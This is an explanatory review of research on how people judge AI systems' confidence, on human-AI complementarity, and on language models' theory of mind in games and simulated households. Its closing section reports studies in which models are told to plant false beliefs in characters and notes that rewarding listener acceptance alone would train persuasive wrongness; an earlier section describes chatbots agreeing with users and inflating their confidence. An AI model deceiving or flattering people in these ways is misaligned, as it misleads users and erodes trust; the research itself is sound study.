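In another experiment, 52 people made a choice, saw what a person or an algorithm had chosen, and could then change their answer. Their first choice differed from the advice on 36 per cent of trials, and they switched on about 30 per cent of those. In the fitted statistical model, the odds of switching were about four times as high when the advice came from the algorithm, although both advisers were equally accurate.

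Participants did not rate the advisers' confidence in this experiment, so they may have followed the algorithm simply because they thought it was more competent. Switching also had little effect on their accuracy on average, because the advisers were about as accurate as they were. Switching as often would do harm if the algorithm were worse than its user.

### What a chatbot's explanation conveys

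A chatbot usually explains its answer, which gives users more information for judging whether it is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can tell from these explanations whether the answer is right. In their first set of experiments, 122 people read questions with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers compared people's estimates with confidence scores based on the models' token probabilities, which the participants could not see.

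The table shows how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, measured as the area under the curve, where 0.5 is chance.

| | Model's internal confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had useful information about which answers were likely to be right, but most of it did not reach the readers. Readers also tended to overestimate how often the models were right on the exam questions. The choice of questions may have contributed. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, and the models got only about half of them right. People used to seeing chatbots answer easier questions would expect them to do better. That could explain why readers were too confident overall, but not why they were so poor at telling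 right answers from wrong ones.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers told the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", whatever their internal confidence. They also varied the length of the explanation. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The 179 readers trusted answers more when the wording was more confident and when the explanation was longer. But longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The area was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is A".

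These models are old, and newer ones write differently. But the effect of length probably depends more on the readers than on the model, and most of these readers lacked the expertise to check the explanations. A longer explanation should help someone who can check it, as when Ben explains why the ball cannot cost 10 cents.

Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In these cases, readers' estimates were better calibrated and distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones more clearly. This is promising, but it comes from sorting existing answers, and nobody in the experiment used a model whose wording always matched its confidence.

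The matching also did not improve people's own answers to the exam questions. They had learned when to doubt the model but had nothing better to rely on. When they rejected its answer, their own was right 33 per cent of the time, while the model's was right 39 per cent of the time.

### When the less accurate adviser is more useful

Suppose Anna has some knowledge of her own and is right 70 per cent of the time. She can consult one of two AI advisers. Adviser A is right 80 per cent of the time and always expresses the same confidence, so she does best to follow it every time. Adviser B is right only 75 per cent of the time, but its confidence is informative.

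| | Share of questions | B is right | Anna is right | She should follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is sure | 60% | 95% | 70% | B |
| B is unsure | 40% | 45% | 70% | Herself |

If she follows B only when its confidence is high, she gets 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 70 = 85 per cent right. Although B is the less accurate adviser, it is more useful to her because she can tell when to ignore it.

This assumes Anna is still right 70 per cent of the time on the questions B finds hard. If she finds them hard too and gets only half of them right, her total with B falls to 77 per cent, and she should choose A. The two advisers are equally useful when she gets 57.5 per cent of those questions right.

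Anna can use her own confidence, as she can use B's, to decide whose answer to take. As in the quiz with Ben, she can keep her answer when she is sure and take her partner's when she is not, even if her partner's confidence never varies.

Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Metacognitive sensitivity* that measures of an AI system's metacognitive sensitivity will be important for deciding when to trust it. They note that users often trust a system more when it expresses high confidence, even if it is inaccurate. They did not test their argument experimentally, but Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, derived a formula for the benefit of this sensitivity and tested the idea on people.

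Their model assumes that an adviser's confidence in its right answers forms one bell curve and its confidence in its wrong answers forms another, once the scores are converted to log-odds. The distance between the centres, in standard deviations, is d. (This d measures metacognitive sensitivity and is not the same as d′.) Let h be the person's accuracy and θ the adviser's. The person should follow the adviser whenever its confidence is above the point at which it is as likely to be right as she is. Her accuracy is then

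P = θ[1 − Φ(r)] + h[θΦ(r) + (1 − θ)Φ(r + d)]

where r = (logit h − logit θ)/d − d/2. Here logit p is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. Φ(r) is the share of the adviser's right answers that fall below the cut-off, and Φ(r + d) is the share of its wrong answers that do. The first term therefore counts the right answers she accepts from the adviser. The second takes the questions on which she relies on herself and multiplies their share by her accuracy.

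In the experiment, 110 people watched three-second animations of coloured dots and chose which of four colours was the most common. They rated their confidence, saw an AI assistant's answer with a confidence score from 0 to 100, and could then revise their own. After every trial they learned the right answer. Each person did 100 trials with one of five assistants. The last column of the table shows what the formula gives for each group's average accuracy.

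| Assistant's accuracy | Assistant's sensitivity (area) | People alone | People with advice | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

The fifth assistant was no more accurate than the people it advised. Yet those people did better than people advised by the first three assistants, which were right more often. These differences in people's performance were statistically significant. People came close to the formula's figures, although the formula treats each person as equally accurate on every question. Someone who knew when to trust her own answer could do better than it predicts.

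The conditions were unusually favourable because participants got precise numbers and feedback on every answer. An area of 0.99 is also far above what language models usually achieve. The second assistant's 0.76 is closer to those of the models Steyvers and colleagues tested, and people using it scored only three points higher than the assistant did alone.

Li and Steyvers also note that sensitivity makes no difference to a person who can only guess, because that person should always follow the adviser, however unsure it is. Most readers of the exam questions were close to this position, which helps explain why better information about the model's confidence did not improve their answers. That information could still have helped if they had been able to consult an expert or a slower, more capable model when the first one was unsure.

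### Whether people and AI systems do better together

Complementarity means that a person and an AI system together do better than either alone. In the dots experiment, it became more likely as the assistant's sensitivity increased. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, a review by Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), reports less encouraging earlier results. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. The review also cites an analysis of 52 clinical studies that found almost no cases of full complementarity.

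Complementarity is hard to achieve, as is collective benefit in human pairs. A doctor may do much better with an AI system than without it and still do worse than the system alone. More capable systems do not necessarily make complementarity easier, because a person has less to add to a system that is nearly always right.

One obstacle is that people and machines often find the same cases hard. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, describe a study by Zhang and colleagues in which people saw an AI system's confidence scores. They sensibly accepted more of its high-confidence recommendations, but their decisions did not improve, because they also struggled with the cases where its confidence was low.

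People may also be poor judges of their own answers. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* reports a meta-d′ of 0.09 for people guided by a human and 0.13 for people guided by an AI system. Both figures are close to zero, so people's confidence gave little indication of when they should trust themselves over the adviser. In research on advice generally, *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* reports that people's metacognitive skills predicted how close they came to making the best use of advice.

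Complementarity is still possible despite both obstacles. Moghaddam and Alipour cite mathematical work showing conditions under which combining a person's confidence with a system's calibrated confidence guarantees a gain, even when the partners are unequal. A computer can combine the two, which avoids errors in how people weigh them, but at least one partner must still provide useful confidence ratings.

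### Numbers, words and hedges

The dots experiment shows that people can use numbers, and the experiments with explanations show that they understand the order of "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure". Numbers can express finer differences, but this helps little if a model gives nearly all its answers the same few ratings. The two studies used different tasks, so they do not show which format works better.

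A third option is to show several possible answers. A method called conformal prediction produces sets of answers that contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90 per cent of the time. A doctor would see "A or B" for an uncertain case and only "A" for a clear one. Moghaddam and Alipour cite evidence that such sets improve people's decisions. The rate is guaranteed only on average, over many cases like those used to set up the method, so the chance that a particular set contains the right answer may be higher or lower than 90 per cent.

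Chatbots can also express doubt with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure". Poelitz and colleagues tested hedges in a puzzle task. A person who could see the target pattern described the pieces needed, and GPT-4.1 had to pick them from 24 similar-looking ones. The researchers then showed recordings of these exchanges to 210 other people, who took the instructor's role and said whether they would accept the model's latest move. Each participant saw one version of the messages.

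| What participants received | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with hedges on about half the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

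With only the original message, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones. Hedges on wrong moves helped a lot, but the researchers placed them using the correct answers, which no real system has. When the researchers placed hedges using the model's own uncertainty instead, people accepted far fewer right moves and only slightly fewer wrong ones than with the description alone.

This is a harsh test of hedging because the model's uncertainty did not distinguish right moves from wrong ones at all (the area under the ROC curve was 0.50), so its hedges were no better placed than random ones. The result shows that people act on hedges even when they carry no information. It does not show what would happen if the hedges were based on a moderately informative signal, as in the experiments with exam questions.

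Badly placed hedges do more harm when the model is usually right. In this study it was right on 36 per cent of moves. At that rate, people would have accepted a right move or rejected a wrong one about 56 per cent of the time with the description alone and 54 per cent with the model's own hedges. If the model had been right on 80 per cent of moves and people had accepted right and wrong moves at the same rates as before, these figures would have been 71 and 58 per cent.

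The precise description, which required no estimate of uncertainty, let people compare the piece the model had chosen with the one they wanted, so they accepted fewer wrong moves and no fewer right ones. Similarly, Moghaddam and Alipour report that explanations reduce overreliance only when they make an answer easy to check. The description of a puzzle piece does this, but a long explanation of a physics problem does not if the reader knows no physics.

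### When to show confidence and when to hand over

In the dots experiment, people answered before they saw the assistant's answer, so they had an independent judgement to compare with the advice. Groups benefit in a similar way from collecting everyone's judgement before a discussion. Answering first takes more time, however, and the experiment cannot show how much the order mattered because no group saw the advice first.

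Colombatto and Fleming suggest that a system could warn users when they are likely to overestimate its confidence, for example after a very fast answer. They also suggest telling users how accurate the system is overall, which would address the false beliefs behind the overestimate. Their experiments support the reasoning behind both ideas but did not test either one.

A system can also decline to answer and leave the case to the person. If adviser B did this whenever it was unsure, Anna would get the same 85 per cent right without having to read its poor answers. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes a medical system that answers "I don't know" when the evidence conflicts or patient information is missing, and passes the case to a clinician.

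To decide when to hand questions over to a person, a system needs to estimate that person's accuracy on those particular questions as well as its own. B is right 45 per cent of the time when it is unsure. It should hand those questions to Anna if she gets 70 per cent of them right, but not if she gets only 40 per cent. Few systems make this estimate. Only 10 of the 50 works that Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed modelled uncertainty about the human partner at all.

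Often one question would settle the matter, so the system does not need to hand over the whole task. When Poelitz and colleagues replayed the puzzle instructions to three models, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5 per cent of turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2 per cent and GPT-5 on 16.7 per cent. GPT-5 placed its questions reasonably well, asking on 22 per cent of the turns where the original model had chosen the wrong piece and 11 per cent of those where it had chosen the right one. The other two models asked too rarely to judge whether their questions were well placed.

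The models' uncertainty also failed to reflect an important kind of error. It rose when the researchers made the instructions vaguer, but hardly changed when they added pieces that looked like the right one, even though the models then made many more mistakes. The models often chose a look-alike with almost as much confidence as they had given the right piece. A system that requests help only when its own uncertainty estimate is high will not do so in such cases.

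*Knowing (not) to know* describes two experiments in which experts made predictions for money and could delegate any of them to an AI system. The experts who first received explanations of how the system made its predictions delegated more often, and their confidence matched their own performance more closely. Explaining a system may therefore help people partly by showing them the limits of their own knowledge. This matters because people generally know too little about their own abilities to delegate well, according to research that Moghaddam and Alipour cite.

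### Learning to correct a model's confidence

If a model is right only 70 per cent of the time when it reports 90 per cent confidence, developers can often rescale its confidence to match. Poor sensitivity is harder to fix because, as Li and Steyvers note, doing so usually requires changes to the model or its training. A user can also learn to treat "90" as 70, but she has to find out how often the model is right.

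Checking 20 answers may not be enough to tell whether a model's stated confidence is accurate. Suppose Anna checks 20 answers that a model gave with 90 per cent confidence. If each answer really has a 90 per cent chance of being right, she will find at least 16 right answers about 96 per cent of the time. But if each has only a 70 per cent chance, she will still find at least 16 about 24 per cent of the time, and could easily conclude that the model's confidence is accurate. She would also need to check each subject separately, and start again when the same numbers mean something different in a new version of the model.

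Some evidence suggests that people do learn from experience. Poelitz and colleagues describe research by Rechkemmer and Yin in which a system's observed accuracy affected whether people accepted its answers more than its stated confidence did. In the experiments with stripes, the extra confidence people attributed to machines also declined as they watched. But it did not disappear, and human partners who bet on their answers failed to learn whose confidence deserved more trust. It may be easier to learn how often a partner is right than what the partner's confidence means.

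Better calibration does not always improve joint performance. Li and Steyvers cite several studies in which it did and one that found exceptions. People often give advice too little weight, so an adviser that exaggerates its confidence could by chance push them closer to the right weight. But the same exaggeration would lead users who already trusted the adviser enough to give its advice too much weight.

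Most of this evidence comes from single sessions. Only 11 of the 50 works that Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed observed people beyond one episode, so researchers know much less about people who use the same assistant for months.

### Drift in users' own confidence

People who use a chatbot repeatedly may become more confident in their beliefs without learning anything that justifies it. Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, describe how this could happen. A user's beliefs influence the questions she asks, and chatbots tend to agree with their users. She takes the fluent, agreeable reply as support and asks a narrower question next time. Each exchange seems harmless, so she may not notice how much her confidence has grown.

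Suppose Anna is 60 per cent sure that a neighbour caused some damage, and she asks a chatbot three differently worded questions that all suggest he did. If the chatbot agrees each time only because of her wording, she has no new evidence and should still be 60 per cent sure.

Lopez-Lopez and colleagues propose a research framework and present no data of their own. They mention cases such as a lawyer who cited non-existent court decisions, but these cases don't show how common drift is. The closest evidence comes from the experiments on confidence matching, though participants in the experiments by Friedemann and colleagues believed their computer partner was a person.

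A partner's confidence might affect people's own confidence differently when they know the partner is a machine. The effect could be stronger, because people tend to see machines as more confident than humans. It could also be weaker, because people have less reason to be polite to a machine or to make sure that both partners have a say. An experiment could test this by pairing people with the same program, labeled either as a person or as a machine, and measuring how confident they are in answers they later give alone.

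Lopez-Lopez and colleagues suggest habits that might limit drift. Before starting, users can decide whether they want the system as a tool, an adviser or a brainstorming partner. During the conversation, they can ask for the strongest counterargument, and pause if they keep rephrasing the same question. Before an important decision, they can wait and check an independent source.

The independent source is probably the most useful of these, because it can contradict both the user and the chatbot. The chatbot's counterargument may remind Anna of something she overlooked, but it is weak evidence about who caused the damage, because a chatbot can argue fluently for almost any position. She can also write down how sure she is before the conversation starts. If she is more sure by the end, she can look for a new fact that explains the change.

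## Whether AI systems model what their partners believe

Even an accurate report of uncertainty can mislead if the speaker misjudges what the listener knows. Suppose Anna sends a chatbot a photograph of a crack in her wall, and it replies that the cause is "probably just the plaster". Anna knows nothing about buildings, so she may stop worrying. A surveyor may take the same words to mean that the foundations could still be sinking, and measure the crack.

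What the listener has already heard matters too. Suppose the chatbot is 75 per cent sure of its answer, based only on a survey that Ben has also read and that left him 75 per cent sure. If he treats the answer as independent evidence, he will become 90 per cent sure. A chatbot that kept track of what Ben had read would mention the survey, and he would stay at 75 per cent. To do that, it needs something like mentalizing as well as a good estimate of its own uncertainty.

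### Stories about false beliefs

Researchers can easily give a language model the false-belief task, because the test is a short story followed by a question. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes BigToM, a large set of such stories from 2023. GPT-4 gave human-like answers on many of them, but not consistently. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond false beliefs, with over 8,000 questions covering 46 kinds of test. The 22 models tested, including GPT-5.1, still performed unevenly.

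A good score on false-belief stories may be weak evidence that a model can infer beliefs. Models learn from text that contains many versions of these stories, and the character who leaves the room nearly always comes back with a false belief, so a model could answer correctly by recognising the plot. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Beyond Sally-Anne* and add that a model may infer a belief correctly and still fail to use it sensibly.

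Their reply was to design a game in which the right move depends on who knows what. Two copies of a model each play a character with a profession. Both see the same four words and must choose the same one without communicating. Suppose one is a nurse, the other is a carpenter, and the words are "syringe", "hammer", "gloves" and "water". The best choice changes with what the players know about each other:

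| Who knows the other's profession | Word both should choose | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Gloves | It suits both professions |
| Only the nurse | Hammer | The carpenter can only go by his own profession, and the nurse knows this |
| Neither | Water | It has nothing to do with either profession |

Both players receive instructions that state who knows what. Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word one time in 16.

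Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable of the 14 models, chose the expected word nearly every time, whether one or both players knew the other's profession. Most of the others did so in 20 to 30 per cent of games when only one player knew. When neither knew, they almost always failed unless the prompt told them to consider the other player's knowledge, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled without that prompt. In the typical egocentric mistake, the nurse chose "syringe" or "gloves" as if the carpenter knew her profession, much as people in Keysar's game reached for a roll of tape that their partner could not see.

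Gemini 3.1 Pro had some advantages, since it wrote the game's ten scenarios and played with a copy of itself, which would have the same word associations. But each set of words appeared under all three conditions, so a fixed preference for certain words cannot explain why its choice changed with what the players knew. The other models were much smaller or lighter, so the results show a gap between Gemini and those models, but not how other leading models would perform.

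### Acting on a partner's belief

A model can also show that it understands beliefs by causing others to hold them. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave models a goal such as making Liam believe that an object is in one room when it is in another. The model could move objects and send characters in and out of rooms, and the characters believed whatever they had last seen. To mislead Liam, the model had to let him see the object, send him away and then move the object. Harder goals involved one character's belief about what another believed, or several beliefs at once.

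The researchers also turned each task into a story with questions about the same beliefs. A model passed this version only if it answered every question correctly. The table shows the results for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

| | Answered the questions | Produced the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
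| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

Most of these models were far better at answering questions than at acting. GPT-5 did about equally well at both, but whether it answered a task's questions correctly did little to predict whether it would act correctly. It produced the right beliefs in 82 per cent of the tasks whose questions it had answered correctly, and in 73 per cent of the others. It was the only model that did better than the human participants, 40 people who each did 15 tasks by dragging pictures on a screen.

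The weaker models may have failed at planning rather than at understanding beliefs, since the task requires a sequence of moves that achieves all the goals together. Slater and colleagues also accept that the successful models might have used shortcuts. They note that models' success varied more than people's between settings such as a hotel and a wedding reception, which could happen if models relied on word associations. GPT-5's success rate had a standard deviation of about four percentage points between settings, compared with two for people. But with only 88 tasks in each setting, chance alone could produce a spread of about four points.

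In the tasks above, the characters obeyed every instruction. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) put several AI agents in a simulated house where each had private information and could send only a few messages. For example, one agent might know which cabinet an object belongs in, but only its partner can enter the room with that cabinet. A task was complete if the objects ended up in the right places. Afterwards, the researchers asked each agent what its partners knew.

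To rule out failures caused simply by trouble moving around a house, they kept only tasks that agents could complete when everyone had all the information. They then built an ordinary set and a hard set. The table gives average single-attempt results for four of the seven models.

| | Ordinary set: task done | Ordinary set: questions right | Hard set: task done | Hard set: questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
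| Gemini-Pro | 39% | 28% | 7% | 63% |
| Gemini-Flash | 43% | 28% | 4% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18% | 18% | 3% | 44% |
| o3 | 13% | 34% | 5% | 53% |

Juneja and colleagues emphasise that no model completed any hard task in all three of its attempts, while the seven models answered 45 per cent of the questions correctly on average. That comparison is uneven, because the task result requires three successes in a row and the question result is an average of single attempts. The gap is still large when both are measured on single attempts, with about 5 per cent success on the hard tasks and 45 per cent on the questions.

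At least part of this gap comes from how the hard set was made. A program wrote new tasks after seeing examples, 90 per cent of which were tasks that leading models had failed to complete. It did not select for questions the models had failed to answer, and Gemini-Pro answered far more of them correctly in the hard set than in the ordinary one. In the ordinary set, both Gemini models were better at acting than at answering, so it is not generally true that models can report beliefs but not use them. Because a model can be better at either one, a test of one ability is a poor substitute for a test of the other.

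The researchers examined 40 of the failures and traced 37 to problems with sharing or using knowledge. In seven, an agent had a fact that its partner needed but sent it only after the partner had guessed wrong. In eight, an agent did its part of the job, such as opening a fridge, but never made sure that the teammate who needed to know had found out. In four, agents wasted scarce messages on the wrong partner or on something unimportant.

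These tests only partly answer the objection about familiar stories. A game with new rules is harder to solve from memory, and a task that generates new versions of itself is harder to learn in advance, but a model might still find some regularity that the test designers overlooked. Google and OpenAI have also announced newer models than the ones in these tests, so some of the failures may already be out of date.

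### Descriptions that fit more than one thing

Human speakers misjudge their listeners too. Research reviewed by Poelitz and colleagues shows that people often begin with a short description and partly wrong assumptions about what the other person knows. They then use questions and corrections to reach an understanding good enough for the purpose, a process psychologists call grounding. Pairs who repeatedly describe the same odd shapes settle on names for them and need fewer words each time.

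Grounding depends on someone noticing when a description is not good enough. In the puzzle task from the last section, the person describing a piece cannot see the pieces the model has to choose from. If she asks for "the pink spiral" and there are two, only the model can detect the problem.

The researchers first compared ways of measuring GPT-4.1's uncertainty. The model chose the right piece 53 per cent of the time, but its token probabilities implied an average confidence of 97 per cent. When asked separately how likely each piece was to be right, it gave its chosen piece 55 per cent on average, close to its real accuracy. Neither measure separated right choices from wrong ones very well, with areas under the curve of 0.64 and 0.65.

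As the last section described, the models' uncertainty rose as instructions became vaguer, but look-alike pieces barely affected it. From the clearest instructions to the vaguest, the share of wrong choices rose from 0 to 77 per cent, and the models more often held back from placing a piece. Their uncertainty rose from about that of someone choosing between four equally likely pieces to that of someone choosing between 16.

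Look-alikes raised the share of wrong choices from 19 to 50 per cent. A model that recognised that several pieces fitted should have divided its confidence among them, but models often switched to a single wrong piece. With images, the piece a model had most confidence in changed on 38 per cent of turns, and 79 per cent of those changes were to a look-alike, compared with about 15 per cent expected by chance.

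This explains why the models so rarely asked for clarification when similar pieces were present, but it does not show that they failed to consider what their partner could see. They may have had trouble telling the pieces apart. Supporting this, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 53 to 66 per cent when it received a written description of the pieces instead of a picture, and GPT-5's rose from 58 to 72. When the models did ask, they nearly always named the piece that was causing the confusion. The person then learns that her description fits more than one piece, which she could not have known before.

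### Training a model on how a listener responds

The Brier-score training described earlier rewards a model for stating a number that matches its accuracy. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) instead rewards models for their effect on a listener. An answer can sound certain because of a confident tone or an invented detail, even without a number or a word like "sure". A listener responds to all of these cues, so training on the listener's response can change them together.

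The training uses two language models, a speaker and a listener. The speaker writes ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions. The listener estimates how likely each answer is to be right, and the researchers count it as accepted if this estimate is above a fixed cut-off. They tell the listener to ignore what it knows and remove the answer itself from the text, so it has to judge mainly by how the speaker sounds. They then rank the four possible outcomes:

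| | Listener accepts | Listener rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Best | Third |
| Wrong answer | Worst | Best |

For each question, the researchers pair a higher-ranked response with a lower-ranked one and train the speaker to make the higher-ranked response more likely and the other less likely. The ranking counts it as worse for the listener to believe a wrong answer than to doubt a right one, so the training favours caution.

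Training three models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters made the listener much better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, with an average gain of 0.21 in the area under the curve. The improvement carried over to people, who accepted 47 per cent fewer wrong answers from a trained model and did not reject significantly more right ones. The trained models hedged more when they were likely to be wrong, said "I don't know" more often, and sounded more authoritative when they were right.

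These results come from 2024 models answering trivia questions, and the human test used only 100 questions. The listener also never knew anything about the subject, which suits Anna better than Ben, who would rather know why the chatbot blames the plaster. A speaker trained this way learns what convinces a typical novice. To learn to adapt to each listener, it would need to train with listeners who have different knowledge, and the published results do not show whether that would work.

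### Groups of AI agents

AI agents increasingly work with each other as well as with people, and some are built to model their partners' beliefs. Westby and Riedl (2023), in *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams*, designed agents that use Bayes' rule to infer what each team member believes from the messages the team exchanges, much as inverse planning infers beliefs from actions. They used data from 145 people who solved a problem by chat in 29 teams of five. These people had trouble combining what their teammates told them, especially when there were many messages, and gave too little weight to useful but ambiguous information.

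Westby and Riedl say their agent could suggest interventions that would make a team perform better than people alone. The teams in their data had no AI member, so this is a claim about what such help could achieve. The model also measured how well people tracked their teammates' beliefs. Calculated from the first quarter of a team's messages, this measure explained about 8 per cent of the variation in final performance, a small share but far more than earlier methods explained.

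A simpler approach is to tell language models to think about each other. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents play a guessing game. Each agent names a whole number, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, aren't told the group's size, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

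Agents that all think alike do badly in this game. Suppose ten agents have a target of 55. If each says 6, the total is 60, which is too high. If each then says 5, the total is 50, which is too low. Agents that follow the same rule can alternate like this forever, although five 6s and five 5s would reach the target. Devaine's simulated players had a similar difficulty in the battle of the sexes, where two shallow players on the same level did badly together.

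Riedl ran 200 groups of AI agents under each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, they also received a persona with an occupation and a personality. In the third, they were also told to think about what other agents might do. Agents given this instruction differed from each other more consistently, for instance by always guessing higher or lower than the rest. Their current guesses also helped to predict the group's next error, unlike in the other two conditions. Riedl takes this as a sign that the agents had begun to act as a group.

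But the groups told to think about each other did not solve the game significantly more often. In a further analysis, the instruction appeared to help indirectly, by making the agents' contributions more complementary, but this effect narrowly missed statistical significance. The results, which come from a single game, show that a prompt can change how agents coordinate, but they are only weak evidence that this improves their performance.

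More reasoning can even hinder agents. Agents based on Qwen3, a model that reasons at length before answering, sometimes got stuck in endless loops as they tried to reconcile their own strategy with the group's feedback. In some of these loops, they were trying to model the other agents' thinking. The hunters in the stag hunt face the same regress and also need a reason to stop.

### People who consider what an AI system knows

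Mentalizing also matters for the human partner. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) analysed data from 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without an AI system. Using a statistical model that accounted for each problem's difficulty, they found that solving problems alone and solving them with AI were distinct abilities. People who were better at inferring and adapting to others' perspectives did better with AI, but not when they worked alone.

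If these people had simply been more intelligent, they should also have done better alone. Riedl and Weidmann also report that the quality of the AI's responses varied with how much a user was taking the AI's perspective at that moment. A fixed trait such as intelligence cannot explain changes within the same person, but attention might, since a user who is concentrating may both write more considerate messages and get better replies. An experiment that taught some users to consider what information the AI system has and lacks could test whether perspective-taking causes the better responses.

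There is a practical reason for the link. Anna has lived with the crack for ten years and knows that it has never grown, but a chatbot given one photograph does not have this information. If she thinks about what the chatbot is missing, she will mention the crack's history, and the answer may change.

The study found that people gained 29 percentage points from working with GPT-4o and 23 from working with the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. People with lower ability gained the most. However, the study compared these results only with those of people working alone, so the gains do not show complementarity.

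### Producing false beliefs

A speaker who knows what a listener will believe can use this knowledge to inform or mislead. Listener-aware training rewards a listener's acceptance of an answer only when the answer is right. If developers rewarded acceptance alone, the same procedure would teach a model to sound convincing whether or not it was right. Training on users' approval carries a similar risk.

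The tasks in which models had to produce beliefs are more direct evidence. Slater and colleagues found that every model was better at producing true beliefs than false ones, which they see as encouraging. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about a sixth as high with false beliefs as with true ones. But the human participants also found false beliefs harder, probably because misleading someone requires hiding things from them. The difference therefore reflects difficulty rather than reluctance. The difference was also much smaller for GPT-5, the best model, so this difficulty may offer less protection as models improve.

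Other evidence suggests that models are not yet good at hiding information when their partners can respond. In half of the household tasks, each agent had both a private goal and a shared one. Some agents announced their private goals immediately, which let their partners block them, and others pursued those goals so hard that they damaged the shared plan.

Neither study shows how often a model would try to mislead someone without being told to. Slater and colleagues told the model which false beliefs to create, without giving it a motive, and the characters went wherever the model sent them. A real person might refuse to leave the room, or come back and check.
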